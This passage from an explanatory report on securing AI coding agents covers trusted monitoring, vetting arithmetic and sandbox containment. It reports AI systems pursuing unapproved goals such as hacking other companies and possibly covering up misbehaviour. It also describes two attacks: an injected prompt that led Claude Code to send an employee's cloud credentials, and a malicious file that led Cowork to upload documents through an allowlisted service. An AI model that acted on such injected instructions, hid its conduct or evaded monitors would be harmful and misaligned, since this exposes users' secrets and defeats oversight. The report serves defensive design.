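So far, the danger has mostly come from outside the agent or from its mistakes. Trusted monitoring, in which a weaker but more trusted model watches the agent, addresses the possibility that the agent itself has bad aims. It compares with vetting and action checks as follows:

| | Vetting | Action check | Trusted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer distrusts | The environment | The proposed action, whatever its cause | The acting agent |
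| What the checking model receives | Files, tool descriptions, web pages | The proposed action and usually the user's request | The agent's actions, and often its reasoning |
| When it checks | Before the agent reads, loads or runs the material | Just before the action | During the work or afterwards |

The categories can overlap, since a trusted monitor may also judge actions just before they run. They differ most in the choice of model. For vetting, a developer usually wants the most capable model available. In trusted monitoring, the most capable model may be the one under suspicion, and a copy of it could share its aims. A weaker model may be easier to trust but is more likely to miss something. A research agenda from AISI calls for tests of how likely a monitor is to scheme, and for training that makes trusted monitors better at finding vulnerabilities.

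A clean environment doesn't restrain an agent with bad aims. Even if every file in the date library is what it appears to be and every dependency is pinned, an agent that wanted to weaken the library could write a flaw into its own patch. The reviewer couldn't have found that flaw, because it didn't exist at the time of the review.

A simple calculation shows how much vetting can achieve. Let e be the chance that a task goes wrong because of a harmful environment, m the chance that it goes wrong because of the agent's own aims, and p the share of harmful environments that the reviewer misses. If both risks are small, then

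risk without vetting ≈ e + m

risk with vetting ≈ p × e + m

Suppose e is 1%, m is 0.1% and p is 10%. Vetting reduces the total risk from 1.1% to 0.2%. Half of the remaining risk comes from the agent, and even a perfect reviewer would not reduce that half.

Monitoring can't replace vetting either. If the date library's setup script steals keys, the monitor may see only that the agent ran the script, which is a normal step in fixing the bug.

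It is unclear how large m is today. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, is less reassuring. It discusses more recent incidents in which AI systems pursued goals that their supervisors would not have approved, such as hacking other companies. Those systems left plenty of evidence, but Rein advises developers not to rely on that, and to treat an agent's reasoning, actions and other outputs as untrusted input and protect the systems that record them. For the date library, this means the harness should keep the log outside the agent's reach, and a note from the agent saying a file is safe should not renew an expired verdict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that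 make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Containment

Every model-based check described so far will sometimes fail. Containment limits the resulting damage by restricting what the agent can reach. It works the same way whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or the agent's own aims.

Anthropic describes an attack that none of its model-based defences would have stopped. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, along with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Checks that compare an action with the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox without access to the credentials, or a block on the outgoing connection, would have prevented the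 theft.

Claude Code's optional sandbox uses the operating system to limit file writes to the project folder and block the network by default. It reduced permission requests by 84%, since a person has less need to approve actions that can do little harm. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. The user chooses which folder Cowork can reach, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

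Network limits are hard to get right. Cowork needs Anthropic's own service to function, so that service was on its list of approved addresses. A malicious file caused the agent to upload the user's documents through that service to the attacker's account, and the network limits didn't block it. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permitting everything available there, and it added a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credentials.

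The faulty part was a filter that Anthropic had written itself, while the standard sandboxing software held up. Anthropic concludes that developers should be wary of custom security components. Isolation also prevents companies' usual security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Cowork lets administrators export event logs, but these don't provide live monitoring.

Auto mode doesn't replace any of this. Anthropic describes it as one layer inside a sandbox, and Willison also recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no exposed credentials.

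For the date library, the harness could download the pinned dependencies, then start a disposable container that holds them and a copy of the repository, with no personal files or keys. The container can connect only to the model, through a filter that adds the access key outside the container. If the agent needs to submit its patch, a program outside the container submits it with a credential that can create a pull request in this one repository but can't merge it. Even if the reviewer, the probe and the classifier all failed, hostile code could damage the copy and spoil the patch, but it would have no keys to steal. Running the agent in a sandbox doesn't show whether the patch is sound, so someone still has to review it before merging.
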